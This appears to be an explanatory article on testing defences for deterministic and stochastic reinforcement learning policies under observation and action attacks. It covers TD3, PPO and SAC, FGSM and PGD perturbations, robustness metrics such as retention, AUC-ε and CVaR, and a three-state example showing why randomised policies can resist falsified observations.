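# Testing defences for deterministic and stochastic reinforcement learning policies under attack

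## Deterministic policies, stochastic policies and the attacks on them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and is adjusted by a training algorithm to collect more reward. The trained controller is called a policy, and it is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy gives one fixed action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions. Both kinds can fail badly when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs or outputs, and researchers have been publishing such attacks and defences against them since about 2017. It is difficult to tell whether determinism itself makes a policy easier or harder to attack, mostly because the algorithms that produce the two kinds of policy also differ in several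 other ways.

### One task: the simulated walker

Most of these tests run on simulated bodies. A typical one is a flat, two-legged figure with seven body parts that has to walk to the right. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* documents this task. At each time step the policy receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. It returns an action of six numbers, the torques at the six hinges, each between −1 and 1. The state is the full physical situation inside the simulator, including the distance walked so far, which the default observation leaves out.

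The reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. The torque term is at most 0.006, so the reward depends almost entirely on staying up and moving fast. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. It ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or its tilt passes one radian. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A walker that stands still for the full episode earns about 1,000, and one that keeps up 3 metres per second earns about 4,000. If it moves at that speed but falls after 100 steps, it earns only about 400. An attacker can therefore remove most of the return by tripping the walker early, without slowing it down first.

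Training algorithms also use a critic, a learned estimate of future return. A V critic estimates the expected return from a state, while a Q critic estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a state and then following the policy. During training, a discount factor γ, just below 1, usually shrinks rewards a little more with each step into the future. Test results are normally the plain sum of rewards.

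### DDPG and TD3

The simplest way to use a Q critic is to compare all possible actions and take the one with the highest estimate. This works for a joystick with a few positions but is impractical for joint torques, which can be combined in too many ways. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has 2,187 possible actions even with only three settings per joint. The paper's algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains a second network, the actor, to output one action directly. If the critic's estimate would rise with slightly more torque at one joint, the update shifts the actor towards more torque there.

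DDPG learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that may come from much older versions of the policy. A deterministic actor does not explore on its own, so DDPG adds random noise to its actions during training. Lillicrap and colleagues removed the noise for testing.

DDPG has a weakness that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, traced to the critic. The actor moves towards whatever actions the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake, so the estimates drift upwards. Their repair is twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). One training step goes like this:

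1. Draw a batch of stored steps from the replay buffer. Each holds a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Compute the next action a′ with a slowly updated copy of the actor, and add a little noise to it (standard deviation 0.2, cut off at ±0.5).
3. Form the target y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)), using slowly updated copies of two separate Q critics.
4. Move both critics' estimates for (s, a) towards y.
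5. On every second step only, update the actor along the gradient of the first critic.

Taking the smaller of the two estimates counteracts the upward drift, and the delay gives the critics time to settle before the actor is updated. The noise in step 2 is relevant to robustness because it pushes the critic to give similar actions similar values. Fujimoto and colleagues worried that a deterministic policy can overfit to a narrow peak in the critic's estimate, where one action is rated highly but its close neighbours are not. They expected the smoothing to favour actions that tolerate perturbation, but they offered this as an intuition and ran no attacks. Ordinary return on the walker averaged 4,565 for the full algorithm, 4,034 without the smoothing and 2,579 without the minimum over two critics.

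TD3 also adds exploration noise to its actions, again only in training. Once trained, a TD3 policy is a deterministic function that maps 17 numbers to six. The algorithm has hardly changed since. *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on controlling physical systems, describes the same deterministic actor, delayed update and minimum of two critics.

### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a stochastic policy. For continuous tasks, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for each torque, and a standard deviation sets its width. During training, the policy samples its actions from these distributions, so exploration needs no separate noise.

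PPO has a V critic and no Q critic. It first collects a batch of fresh experience with the current policy. For each action in the batch it then computes an advantage A, roughly how much better things went than the V critic had predicted. If the critic predicted 300 and the steps that followed point to 310, the advantage is +10. The update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, within limits. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

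min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. With A = +10, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 lifts this term from 10 to 12, and raising it further gains nothing, so the update has no reason to push the policy far from the one that collected the data. After several passes PPO discards the batch and collects another. On seven simulated tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same objective as the standard one. Papers write the clipping range (0.2 here) as ε, the letter that attack papers use for the attacker's budget. The two quantities have nothing to do with each other.

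### SAC, and what a comparison of learners can isolate

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents SAC, which trains a stochastic policy, as PPO does, but learns from a replay buffer and takes the minimum of two Q critics, as TD3 does. The objective adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action distribution is, so the policy learns to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), explicitly contrasts SAC with DDPG, which also learns from stored data but has a deterministic actor.

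| Base learner | Policy | Critics | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | deterministic | one Q | replay buffer |
| TD3 | deterministic | two Q | replay buffer |
| SAC | stochastic | two Q, plus a V network in the original version | replay buffer |
| PPO | stochastic | V | fresh batches |

A base learner is the training algorithm to which researchers add a defence. The base learners TD3 and PPO differ in every column of the table, so any of those differences could cause a gap in their performance under attack. TD3 and SAC are more closely matched, though SAC's entropy bonus still separates them. Haarnoja and colleagues tested a deterministic variant of SAC, without the entropy bonus, on a simulated humanoid, and its results varied far more between training runs than those of the stochastic version. The policies were not under attack, so this is evidence only about the stability of training.

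Policies trained with the same learner can also differ widely in quality. In the 2018 comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues, the best average returns on the walker were 4,683 for TD3, 3,318 for PPO and 1,284 for SAC. DDPG reached 1,844 in a public implementation and 3,098 after they re-tuned it. Haarnoja and colleagues, running SAC themselves, found it comparable to the other learners on easy tasks and better on hard ones.

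### Mean actions and sampled actions

An operator can run a trained stochastic policy in two ways, by applying the mean action or by sampling a new action at each step. If the distribution for one torque has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, the mean action is always 0.4, while sampled actions mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.6.

Published evaluations use both mean and sampled actions. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC with its mean action and PPO with its noise turned off. On a four-legged task, they found that the mean action generally gave a higher return than sampling, although the mean isn't always the best available action. Schulman and colleagues scored PPO on the last 100 episodes of each training run, presumably with sampled actions, since PPO samples while it trains.

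A PPO policy run with its mean action is deterministic because it gives one fixed action for each observation. Comparing it with a TD3 policy therefore compares two deterministic policies that were trained differently. Only a test with sampled actions can show whether sampling has any protective effect.

### Observation attacks and action attacks

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on reinforcement learning by target: states, actions, rewards and the model itself. Two of these targets matter for a policy whose weights no longer change.

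In an observation attack, the attacker changes the observation the policy receives but not the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack as replacing the policy's observation of the true state s with a value ν(s) from an allowed set B(s) of nearby values. The policy acts on ν(s), but the simulator computes the next state from s. In the paper's example, a false GPS reading leaves a car's actual position unchanged but causes the car to drive into a wall.

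In an action attack, the policy receives a correct observation, but the attacker changes its chosen action before it is executed. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) represents the executed action as a + δ, where a is the policy's chosen action and δ is the attacker's change. Control errors and differences between a simulator and a real robot produce disturbances of the same form without an attacker.

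A policy can withstand one of the two attacks well and the other poorly, because they exploit different weaknesses. An observation attack works through the policy network, so a tiny change in a sensor reading can produce a large change in torque if the network is very sensitive to its input at that point. An action attack bypasses the network and changes each torque directly, by no more than the attack's limit. Its effect depends on how well the body tolerates slightly wrong torques and how well the policy recovers once it observes the true result.

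### The budget ε

Every test sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed at each step, because the problem would be trivial without a limit on the attacker. The changes that ε permits depend on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each number may move by up to ε independently. The ℓ2 norm limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squares, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. If two numbers move by the same amount and ε = 0.1, each can move by up to 0.1 under ℓ∞, 0.071 under ℓ2 and 0.05 under ℓ1. The gap widens with more numbers. On the walker's 17 readings, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.41.

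Units matter just as much, because the walker's readings mix metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. A shift of 0.1 in torso height is ten centimetres in a permitted range of 1.2 metres, while a shift of 0.1 in forward speed is barely noticeable at 3 metres per second. Some systems rescale each reading by its typical variation before the policy uses it, as DDPG does inside the network, so the same budget permits different shifts depending on whether it is set before or after rescaling. The six torques, by contrast, all range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.1 is always a twentieth of the range.

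### White-box and black-box access

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies its attacks by the channel they alter and the access they need. A white-box attacker has the policy's parameters and can compute exactly how the output responds to each input. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and can only watch the policy, query it or work on a substitute. Substitutes can work well. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), an early survey, describes an attack on deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm for video games, in which over 70% of the perturbations computed on one model also worked on another.

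Black-box attacks can be stronger than white-box ones. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on classifiers, reports research in which networks trained against a simple gradient attack resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, because training had made the gradients uninformative. An attacker who follows those gradients fails, which makes the network look safer than it is.

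### One gradient step, and several

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from work on image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) defines the perturbation as ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker thus moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction does more harm. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes, the same limit applies to every input dimension, so the budget is measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

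A made-up example with two readings shows the mechanics. The torso's tilt is 0.20 rad and its angular velocity is −0.50 rad/s. The attacker has a Q critic and wants to lower its estimate for whatever action the policy takes after the false reading. The critic always evaluates that action in the true state. Let u and v be the changes to the two readings, and suppose that near this point the estimate is

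100 + 200u − 40v − 1000uv

with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. At u = v = 0 the gradient is (200, −40). Lowering the tilt reading and raising the velocity reading both reduce the estimate, so FGSM sets u = −0.1 and v = +0.1. The policy receives (0.10, −0.40), and the estimate falls from 100 to 86. Notice that the velocity reading moved as far as the tilt reading although its gradient was five times smaller. FGSM uses only the sign.

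It also looks only once. The gradient at the start predicted a fall to 76, and the last term in the formula spoiled the prediction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient before each one, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the budget. With steps of 0.05:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Readings after the step | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
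| start | – | (0.20, −0.50) | 100 |
| 1 | (200, −40) | (0.15, −0.45) | 90.5 |
| 2 | (150, 10) | (0.10, −0.50) | 80 |
| 3 | (200, 60) | (0.10, −0.55) | 77 |
| 4 | (250, 60) | (0.10, −0.60) | 74 |

After the first step, the sign for the velocity reading flips, so PGD starts moving that reading in the opposite direction. From step 3 onwards, the tilt reading would go outside the budget, so the attacker holds it at 0.10. The result, 74, is the worst that this formula allows within the budget, and FGSM's result differs from it by 12. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as a method built for speed and reports that the repeated version gives better results on classifiers too. Testing a defence only against FGSM is therefore an easy test.

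Both methods need a function to differentiate, and the base learners differ in what they provide. Zhang and colleagues observe that attackers typically use the critic left over from training, and that this critic can be a poor guide. TD3 trains two Q critics, but PPO trains only a V critic, so anyone who wants to attack a PPO policy through Q must first train a Q critic. Attacks with the same name may therefore differ in strength between the two policies for reasons unrelated to the policies themselves.

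The first FGSM tests on policies date from 2017. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports attacks on policies trained with DQN, TRPO (PPO's predecessor) and A3C on four Atari games. In many cases, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the return by at least half, although a change that small would be lost in conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable, and *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* adds that DQN yields a deterministic policy while the other two train stochastic ones. That fits the idea that randomness protects a policy, but the three learners also differ in how they train. Later tests examined the idea more directly.

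### The defender's problem

A defender wants the policy that does best when the attacker does their worst. Nie and colleagues state this as a max-min problem. For action attacks it reads

max over π, min over ν, of E[ V(s₀) ], with every change δ satisfying ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where π is the policy, ν is the attacker's rule for choosing δ, and E[V(s₀)] is the expected discounted return from the starting state with both in place. For observation attacks the constraint becomes ν(s) ∈ B(s). The order of the two operations matters: the defender commits to a policy, and the attacker then picks the best response to that particular policy.

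The inner problem, finding the worst attacker for a fixed policy, is itself a reinforcement learning problem in which the policy is part of the environment and the attacker earns reward when the walker loses it. Solving it takes a lot of extra simulation, and with neural networks nobody can be sure of having found the true minimum. FGSM and PGD are substitutes that need less computation, but they handle one step at a time, so they can miss an attack that does little harm now in order to set up a fall ten steps later. The return measured under any particular attack is therefore an upper estimate of the worst-case return.

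Image classification has the same two-level structure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combines an inner search for the most harmful input with an outer search for network parameters that do well on such inputs, training the network directly on the perturbed images. Many defences for policies also change training. Zhang and colleagues penalise a policy when its output shifts too much within B(s), and Nie and colleagues train an additional critic to estimate value under a worst-case δ at every future step. Each method produces a new policy, which may also behave differently without an attack.

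Other defences leave the trained policy unchanged and add a filter that tries to detect or correct false observations before the policy acts on them. The same filter can work with a TD3 policy and a PPO policy without retraining either. It offers no protection against action attacks, which change the action after the policy has chosen it. A white-box attacker who knows about the filter can compute gradients through the filter and the policy together, so a fair test of the filter has to include this adaptive attack.

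## Reward and stability metrics

A robustness test produces one return for every combination of episode, attack, perturbation budget and training run. Papers usually reduce these returns to one or two summary statistics per policy, and the choice of statistic can change which policy looks more robust.

### Clean return, attacked return and worst-attack return

Write R for the return of one episode. For a given policy, an attack ν and a budget ε, the return under attack is the average over N test episodes:

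J(ν, ε) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

The clean return J₀ is the same average without an attack. When a tester tries several attacks, the worst-attack return is the lowest of these averages:

W(ε) = min over ν of J(ν, ε)

The tester has to find this minimum separately for each policy, because an attack that ruins one policy may do little to another. In *Towards Robust Policy*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) attacked policies that had learned the walking task from fixed datasets. One attack used the critic from training. It cut the score of TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that stays close to the actions in its dataset, from 73 to 44, and the score of a policy trained with conservative Q-learning from 56 to 37. These losses, 41% and 34%, make the two policies look about equally fragile. A stronger attack first trained a new critic on 10,000 steps of the victim's behaviour. It did slightly less harm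 to TD3+BC but cut the conservative Q-learning policy's score to 14, a loss of 75%.

An average over attacks can hide this kind of failure. Nguyen and colleagues used their low-return datasets to test a defence that trains the actor to give similar actions for similar observations. Averaged over three tasks and four attacks, the defence raised the score of TD3+BC from 25.4 to 25.8, but under the strongest attack the score fell from 17.8 to 17.2. Both changes are much smaller than the differences between training runs, so neither is much evidence of the defence's effect.

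Adding an attack to the test can lower the worst-attack return but never raise it, so a paper that tries ten attacks can make its defence look worse than a paper that tries two. With few episodes, the average return under each attack is also noisy, and the lowest of these averages tends to be too low. Rerunning the strongest attack on fresh episodes removes that error.

### Retention and the area under the curve

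Retention is the return under attack as a share of the clean return:

retention(ε) = J(ν, ε) / J₀

It describes one budget. To cover a range of budgets, a tester can plot return against ε and measure the area under the curve, the AUC-ε. Testers only have returns at a few budgets, so they join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the areas:

AUC-ε = sum over i of (ε_{i+1} − ε_i) · (J_i + J_{i+1}) / 2

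The normalised form divides this by the area that the policy would have if the attack had no effect:

normalised AUC-ε = AUC-ε / (ε_max · J₀)

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, report the normalised form as the main score of their benchmark.

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. Two policies face the same attack at three budgets:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
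| Policy A (invented) | 5000 | 3000 | 1000 |
| Policy B (invented) | 2500 | 2200 | 1900 |

Policy A's area is 0.1 · 4000 + 0.1 · 2000 = 600, and policy B's is 0.1 · 2350 + 0.1 · 2050 = 440. If the attack had no effect, policy A's area would be 0.2 · 5000 = 1000 and policy B's would be 0.2 · 2500 = 500.

| Measure | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 5000 | 2500 | A |
| AUC-ε | 600 | 440 | A |
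| Normalised AUC-ε | 0.60 | 0.88 | B |
| Retention at ε = 0.2 | 20% | 76% | B |
| Return at ε = 0.2 | 1000 | 1900 | B |

The better policy depends on the attacker's budget, ε. If reward is interpolated linearly between the test points, A earns more up to about ε = 0.147 and B earns more beyond it. At ε = 0.1, B retains 88% of its unattacked reward and A retains 60%, but A still earns 800 more.

Ratios favour policies whose clean return is already low. A walker that never applies torque has 100% retention under every observation attack, because it falls over the same way each time. Retention therefore means little unless the clean return is reported with it.

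The area does not show the shape of the curve, and it depends on the largest budget tested. If the invented test had ended at ε = 0.1, the normalised areas would be 0.80 and 0.94 instead of 0.60 and 0.88. The area also gives equal weight to every budget up to ε_max, which suits an attacker who is equally likely to use any of them. It depends on the spacing of the test points too. Mohan and colleagues test at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, so half of the range lies between the last two points. A policy that collapses at 0.03 would get the same area as one that collapses at 0.049.

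Division causes worse trouble when the clean return is small or negative:

- If the clean return is 10 and the attack lowers it to −50, retention is −500%. A loss of 60 points would hardly matter to a policy that started at 5000.
- If the clean return is −100 and the attack lowers it to −200, retention is 200%, as if the attack had helped. An attack that really did help, raising the return to −50, would give 50%.
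- If the clean return is exactly zero, retention has no value at all.

This happened in RoAd-RL, where a weak PPO policy got normalised areas from about −16.7 to 1.9, depending on the attack and the filter. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this policy's values above 1 as robustness.

Even a large positive return has an arbitrary zero point. A good walker's return of 4000 includes a bonus of 1000 for staying upright. An attack that stops the walker but leaves it standing therefore gives a retention of 25%, which would be 0% without the bonus.

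### Scores scaled between two reference returns

A scaled score avoids the arbitrary zero by measuring the average return R̄ from a low reference to a high one:

S = 100 · (R̄ − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

Nguyen and colleagues use the returns of a random policy and an expert policy as their references. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a fixed pair of references for each task, which are 1.63 and 4592.3 for the walker. If the invented policies controlled the walker, A would score 109, 65 and 22 at the three budgets, and B would score 54, 48 and 41. Scores can exceed 100 because the formula has no cap.

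The formula also works when all returns are negative, a case where retention is useless. In one object-pushing task, the references are −146.2 and −23.97, so a return of −85 scores 50.

Within one task, scaling changes the units but not the order of the policies. When a paper averages scores over several tasks, the references determine how much each task counts. If a task's high reference is a mediocre policy, the gap between its two references is small, so a small change in return on that task moves the overall average a lot. The high references in RobustRLlib include an expert's return on some tasks, the threshold for calling the task solved on another, and one particular learner's clean return on others, so a score of 100 means different things on different tasks. Dividing an attacked score by a clean score, as the percentage losses above do, also brings back the division problem for any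 policy whose clean return is close to the low reference.

### Interquartile mean and conditional value at risk

The measures so far use ordinary averages. Two alternatives first sort the N results from lowest to highest, R₍₁₎ ≤ R₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ R₍N₎. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages what remains:

IQM = average of R₍ᵢ₎ for N/4 < i ≤ 3N/4

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the lowest fraction α:

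CVaR_α = (R₍₁₎ + … + R₍k₎) / k, with k = αN

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a walker gets a return of 4000 in 18 of 20 episodes and falls early in the other two, getting 400 each time. Its mean return is 3640, its IQM is 4000, and its CVaR at α = 10% is 400.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the IQM because it resists outliers when there are only a few training runs. This makes sense for measuring how well a training algorithm usually works, since one extreme run can distort a mean over five. It is riskier for a robustness test, because up to a quarter of the results can be complete failures without affecting the IQM, and those failures may be what the test was supposed to find.

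CVaR does not measure typical performance, and it rests on very few episodes. With the 40 episodes that Mohan and colleagues run per seed and budget, a 10% CVaR would average four. CVaR also differs from the worst-attack return W(ε), because it averages the worst episodes under one attack, whereas W(ε) is the average return under the most harmful attack. A cautious tester could combine them by computing the CVaR under every attack and reporting the lowest.

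### Four meanings of stability

Papers also call policies "stable", and the word has at least four meanings:

| Meaning | What the tester varies | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over episodes | the starting state and any random actions, with one trained policy | standard deviation of episode returns |
| Spread over training seeds | the random numbers used in training | standard deviation of the policies' average returns |
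| Early termination | nothing in particular | share of episodes that end in a fall or crash |
| Sensitivity | a small change to the input or state | change in the action or in the later trajectory |

A policy can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. A PPO policy that samples its actions has a source of variation that a TD3 policy lacks, so a wider spread of returns over episodes is not a sign that the PPO policy is weaker against attacks.

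Scores often vary widely between seeds. On one mixed dataset for the walking task, five TD3+BC policies trained by Nguyen and colleagues had an average clean score of 79.1 with a standard deviation of 35.1. Four policies near 95 and one near 16 would produce almost exactly these figures. The IQM of such a group would be about 95, which would not reflect the failed policy.

The standard deviation s describes how much individual policies differ. The standard error describes how uncertain their average is:

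standard error = s / √n

where n is the number of independently trained policies. Here it is 35.1 / √5 = 15.7. More training runs would shrink the standard error, but the standard deviation would settle at whatever value reflects the real differences between runs. A plot with unlabelled error bars is therefore ambiguous, by a factor of 2.2 with five seeds.

The choice of n is another source of error. Testing five policies for 20 episodes each gives 100 returns, but these come from only five independent training runs. If nearly all of the spread lies between policies, dividing by √100 instead of √5 makes the error bar about 4.5 times too narrow. Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake on their robot tasks by averaging each policy's episodes before computing the spread over policies.

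Return can hide falls almost completely. A walker that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps gets a return of about 1000, the same as one that stands still for the whole episode. Chen and colleagues report survival separately from return for a simulated humanoid. The two policies that scored best on return survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions.

Action sensitivity is the size of the change in a policy's output for a small change δ in the observation, ‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖. For a stochastic policy, researchers often measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares whole probability distributions. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence grows with the squared shift of the mean divided by σ². The same shift of 0.1 in the mean of one torque therefore produces a divergence 25 times as large for a policy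 with σ = 0.1 as for one with σ = 0.5. The divergence between two different actions of a deterministic policy is infinite, so a comparison of TD3, which is deterministic, with PPO, which is stochastic, has to use the distance between actions.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained controllers

A large change in one action may be harmless if the body recovers, and a tiny one may be serious if its effects build up. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this build-up. Imagine two copies of a simulated body that start in almost identical states, s₀ and ŝ₀, under the same policy. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run rate at which the gap between them grows:

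λ₁ = lim (1/t) · ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

with the initial gap going to zero and t to infinity. The gap grows roughly like e^(λ₁t). An exponent of 0.05 per step would multiply it by about 148 in 100 steps, while −0.05 would shrink it by the same factor.

A system of this kind has one exponent for each dimension of its state. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, the system is chaotic, meaning that neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region. After a while the two copies look unrelated, although both may still be walking.

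Young and Pugeault trained controllers with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, but not PPO. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to train the policy. They trained each algorithm on seven simulated tasks, with three seeds per task. From each of 20 starting states, they followed displacements of 10⁻⁴ in every state dimension for 1000 steps, resetting their size every ten steps to keep them small enough to measure.

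On the three simple tasks, which involve a point mass or a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small disturbances died out. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on these tasks. On the four harder tasks, three with a walker and one with a running cheetah, all three learners produced chaos. Without control, the exponent was zero on every task, so the instability came from the policies acting on these bodies. In one example, a SAC walker started with its torso tilted by an extra 0.0005 degrees, and after about 50 steps its rewards no longer matched those of the original run.

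SAC and TD3 had exponents of the same sign on all seven tasks. This is weak evidence about the effect of determinism, because the study treats every policy as a fixed map from states to actions and ran its SAC examples deterministically. The measure would need changes to handle sampled actions, since two runs with different random draws diverge even when they start from identical states.

The displacements also differ from an attack in that they alter the true state once and are not chosen to lower the return. An observation attack displaces the body only indirectly, by causing a wrong action. If the exponent is positive, that small displacement can grow even if the attacker does nothing more.

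The gap can grow without reducing reward. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3's states diverged while its rewards converged, because the pole moved differently but stayed in a region with high reward. On the harder tasks, the rewards diverged as well. Even then, a walker half a stride out of step with its copy earns different rewards at each moment but may finish with a similar total. The exponent measures how fast small differences grow but not how much return they remove, so a tester still has to run the attack to measure the loss.

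### A formal-verification test of PPO and TD3

All of these measures depend on the episodes and attacks that the tester runs. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) instead used formal verification, which proves properties of a network for every input in a region of the input space. Their study is relevant here because they applied the same test to PPO and TD3.

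Their measure, the Adversarial Rate, is the percentage of the input region in which the policy breaks a safety rule. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the rule as a set of inputs and a forbidden output, for example "if a sensor detects an obstacle on the left, do not move left".
2. Pass the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The final bounds contain every output that the network could give.
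3. If all of these outputs are allowed, mark the region as safe. If all are forbidden, mark it as unsafe. If the bounds allow both, split the region and repeat on the parts, down to a chosen precision.
4. Divide the total size of the unsafe parts by the size of the original region.

For large unsafe regions, they used a faster approximate version and kept the exact check for rates below 1%.

The first tests used 25 PPO policies from five training seeds in a small grid world. Each policy made about 120,000 moves in ordinary testing without a collision. Verification still found unsafe inputs, with rates of 0.05% to 0.09% for the five seeds. When the policies started near those inputs, collision rates rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

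The comparison with TD3 used a simulated wheeled robot that steers around obstacles. Its policy receives 15 distance readings and two numbers for the target's position, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

| | PPO (5 seeds) | TD3 (4 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collision rate | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Adversarial Rate by seed | 0.8, 1.4, 1.9, 2.1, 2.8% | 1.0, 2.1, 4.5, 6.5% |
| Mean Adversarial Rate | 1.8% | 3.5% |
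| Collision rate near unsafe inputs | 17–23% | 12–34% |
| Mean of that collision rate | 20% | 23% |

Corsi and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs do not depend on the training algorithm and are more likely a property of neural networks in general. The table supports part of this conclusion. All nine policies had unsafe inputs and collided far more often near them, so the problem is not limited to PPO.

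Four or five seeds are too few to tell whether both algorithms have the problem to the same degree. TD3's mean rate is nearly twice PPO's, but the gap of 1.7 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.3, so the true difference could be zero or several points. Two of the four TD3 policies account for most of the observed gap.

Other design choices had effects at least as large. On the same navigation task, the mean rate rose from 1.7% for networks with two layers of 32 neurons to 4.6% for networks with six layers of 256. The location of the unsafe inputs also varied between policies. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the PPO policies near the unsafe inputs of the fifth, the four collided in 1% to 3% of cases, about as often as usual.

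The Adversarial Rate counts all inputs in the region equally, including those the robot will hardly ever encounter. This may be why it predicts collisions inconsistently. Among the TD3 policies, a higher rate always went with more collisions near the unsafe inputs. The PPO policies showed no such pattern, and the one with a rate of 0.8% had more of these collisions than the one with 1.9%.

No one falsified the robot's readings during these runs. The collision test places the robot in a difficult situation and lets it act on what it observes, so it does not measure how much return a policy would lose to an observation attack with a given ε. The verified network has one output for each speed, so it gives a single action for each observation. For PPO, that is presumably the mean action, in which case the effect of sampling was not tested.

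## The 2020 tests of PPO and DDPG under observation attacks

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO and DDPG policies with the same five observation attacks and added the same kind of defence to both. They did not test TD3, so DDPG represents deterministic policies here. They also proved that deterministic policies are no longer always sufficient once an attacker can falsify observations. The proof rests on a three-state example and is weaker evidence that randomness protects PPO than it first appears.

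### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual mathematical model of a task such as walking is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward rule R, a discount factor γ and the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Zhang and colleagues add the set B(s) of false observations that an attacker may present in state s, and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Their attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

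For a fixed policy π, the search for the worst attacker is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard theory guarantees that a worst attacker exists and that it has no need to randomise. In a small problem, a tester can compute the policy's value under this attacker by repeating one update for every state until the numbers settle:

V(s) ← min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

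Here ŝ is the false observation. Nobody can run this update exactly for a walker, whose 17 readings take continuous values.

### A three-state example

The example has two actions, "stay" and "move":

| True state | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | reward 0, remain in S1 | reward 1, go to S2 |
| S2 | reward 1, remain in S2 | reward 0, go to S3 |
| S3 | reward 1, remain in S3 | reward 0, go to S1 |

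(The paper's printed list of transitions differs for S2 and S3, but its rewards and computed values fit only this version.) With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The attacker may present any of the three states at any time.

Without an attack, the best policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which has a value of 100 from every state. The attacker can reduce this to zero. When the true state is S1, it presents S2, so the policy stays. When the true state is S2 or S3, it presents S1, so the policy moves. Every deterministic policy that uses both actions fails in the same way, because the attacker can always trigger the wrong one.

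The attacker cannot affect either of the two remaining deterministic policies because both ignore their observations. A policy that tosses a coin at every step also ignores its observations.

| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack, now under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
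| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |

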